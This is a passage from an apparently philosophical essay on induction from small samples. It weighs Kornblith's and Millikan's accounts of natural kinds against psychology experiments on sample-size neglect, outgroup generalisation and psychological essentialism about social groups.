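Psychologists usually regard trusting small samples as a fallacy. If each birth is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, at least 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 30 per cent of days at a hospital with 15 births a day, and on about 12 per cent of days at one with 45. Most people say such days are equally likely at both hospitals. Experts make similar mistakes. In 1971, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked psychologists how likely a statistically significant result from 20 subjects was to be significant again with ten new subjects. The typical answer was 85 per cent, but the true figure was nearer 50.

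In *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground*, Kornblith (1993) thinks this research gives a one-sided picture of human reasoning. If all members of a group share a property, even one member is a good guide to the rest. Natural kinds have many such properties, so people who generalise from a few members of a natural kind will usually be right if they pick those properties. He thinks evolution has equipped people to do this, and he describes the fit between mind and world as a "dovetail".

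How well this habit works depends on where people apply it. As with the striped and plain tigers, someone who always expects the next member of a group to match the first will be right about 98 per cent of the time if 99 per cent of the group share the property, but only half the time if half of them do. If they met the first kind of group nine times out of ten and the second kind otherwise, they would be right about 93 per cent of the time. If they met both kinds equally often, the figure would be 74 per cent. None of the experiments measures how often people meet each kind of group, so we cannot use them to work out how reliable the habit is overall.

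The experiments give mixed results on whether people adjust the habit to the case. The students who read about floridium and the Barratos did adjust it. But Nisbett and colleagues also asked 157 students to advise David, who was choosing between two colleges. His friends had spent far longer at both and preferred one, but he had liked the other on a one-day visit. In this version, 74 per cent of the students recommended the college he had liked. In a second version, David had picked what to see at random, by dropping a pencil on lists of classes and places. This made his day a better sample, yet only 56 per cent recommended that college. The students seem to have been reminded by the random selection that one day is a small sample, which was equally true in the first version.

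Lejarraga and Hertwig reviewed the methods of research on statistical reasoning and found that the experiments behind the gloomier conclusions gave participants little chance to learn during the task, which is a reason not to be too pessimistic. For example, someone who has watched births at two hospitals for a year may judge better than someone who has read two sentences about them.

Sankey (1997), in *Induction and Natural Kinds*, points out that Kornblith takes the success of induction for granted and infers that kinds must exist to explain it. This doesn't answer Hume's problem of induction, and neither does Millikan's account. Sankey's own account is weaker on artefacts. He suggests that people generalise well about them only when natural kinds are responsible, since a speeding car is dangerous for the same reason as a charging buffalo. This explains why the car is dangerous, but not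 how a mechanic knows where to find the distributor in the next Valiant. Kornblith's defence of small samples would cover more of everyday life if it included Millikan's historical kinds, though it would then have to allow for exceptions.

### Social groups and hidden essences

People also generalise from a few members of social groups, which is much less safe. In 1980, George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers videos of a man making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. Half of the students at each university thought the man was from their own university, and half thought he was from the other. They then estimated how 100 men in the same situation had chosen. Students at both universities generalised more when they thought the man was from the other university. At least some of them must have misjudged how much the men varied, because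 if the men at Rutgers really were more alike, the Rutgers students should have generalised more about Rutgers too.

Nisbett and colleagues repeated this with 115 Michigan students, who watched videos of men supposedly from Michigan or Ohio State. The difference was about as large as before, though in this smaller sample it could more easily have been due to chance. The researchers also asked some students beforehand to list the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question. These students generalised more from the man in the video, although they had learned nothing new about anyone's taste in music.

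Many psychologists attribute such judgements to psychological essentialism, the tendency to believe that members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony introduced the term in 1989. In a well-known test, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman told four-year-olds about a calf that grew up among pigs. Most of the children said that it would still moo and have a straight tail.

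The same way of thinking leads to errors about people. In 2015, Krista Byers-Heinlein and Bianca Garcia asked five- and six-year-olds about a duckling raised by dogs and a baby born to English-speaking parents but raised by an Italian-speaking family. Children who had learned a second language after their first were more likely than monolingual children to say, correctly, that the baby would speak Italian, but also more likely to say that the duck would bark. They had become readier to attribute properties to upbringing without learning which ones depend on it, so they were more accurate about the baby but less accurate about the duck.

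The words adults use can encourage such beliefs. Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek (2012) read four-year-olds and adults a picture book about Zarpies, an invented group of people who differed in race, sex and age. Those who heard general statements, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", were more likely to think that a Zarpie's traits were inborn than those who heard the same things about individual Zarpies.

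Later results qualify this. Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil found in 2019 that general statements led people to treat a group as a kind, but not always to think it had an inner essence, though they were more likely to think so if the statements concerned biological traits. In 2021, Elena Hoicka and colleagues reported that such statements led people to generalise about new social groups but not to essentialise them. Millikan's account requires that people can expect the members of a group to be alike without believing that they share a hidden nature, and these results suggest that they can.

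A mistaken belief in an essence can still lead to good predictions. On Millikan's account, someone who thinks that every cat has the same inner nature is wrong about why cats are alike, but will still be right about where the next cat's spleen is. The belief is more harmful when it is about people, because many of the similarities within a social group have causes that can change. Kornblith's defence therefore does not extend to every group that people treat as a natural kind. People may generalise from a few cases in the same way about shreebles and Zarpies, and may not notice the difference between the two.

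### What the experiments could refute

It would have been hard to maintain Millikan's view that people use templates in learning if Nisbett's students had generalised about obesity as confidently as about conductivity, or if children who had met many categories never became better at telling which properties carry over. She expects templates to improve with experience, so four-year-olds' confusion about weight does not refute her account, but equally confused adults would be a problem for it.

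Millikan's account would also face a problem if people had to describe a kind, or believe in its essence, before they could generalise about it. Sloutsky and colleagues come closest to showing something like this, because on their view young children respond to similarities and treat a shared name as just another similarity. Millikan can accept that children use similarities to recognise a kind, but not as easily that a four-year-old's expectations always follow similarities alone, even when the child has good evidence that a fish that looks like a dolphin is a fish.

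None of these results would affect her account of kinds, since cats would still be alike even if no one generalised from one cat to another. To test that account, we have to study cats, jade and cars rather than people's expectations about them.

The rats provide an indirect link between the two. If rats evolved to associate illness with taste because this kept their ancestors alive, taste must often have been a reliable sign of what was in those ancestors' food. But this is evidence about the conditions in which rats evolved, not about any later food, as the X-ray experiment showed.

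A more direct comparison would need real groups with known properties. For the shreeble question, researchers could use museum collections to measure how often two birds of the same species match in colour, and then ask people to predict the result. Male common blackbirds are black and females are brown, so two adults picked at random from equal numbers of each would match only about half the time. A student who expected 95 per cent of an unfamiliar species to match the first bird would be far too confident if the species varied like blackbirds, but about right if it were as uniform as crows.
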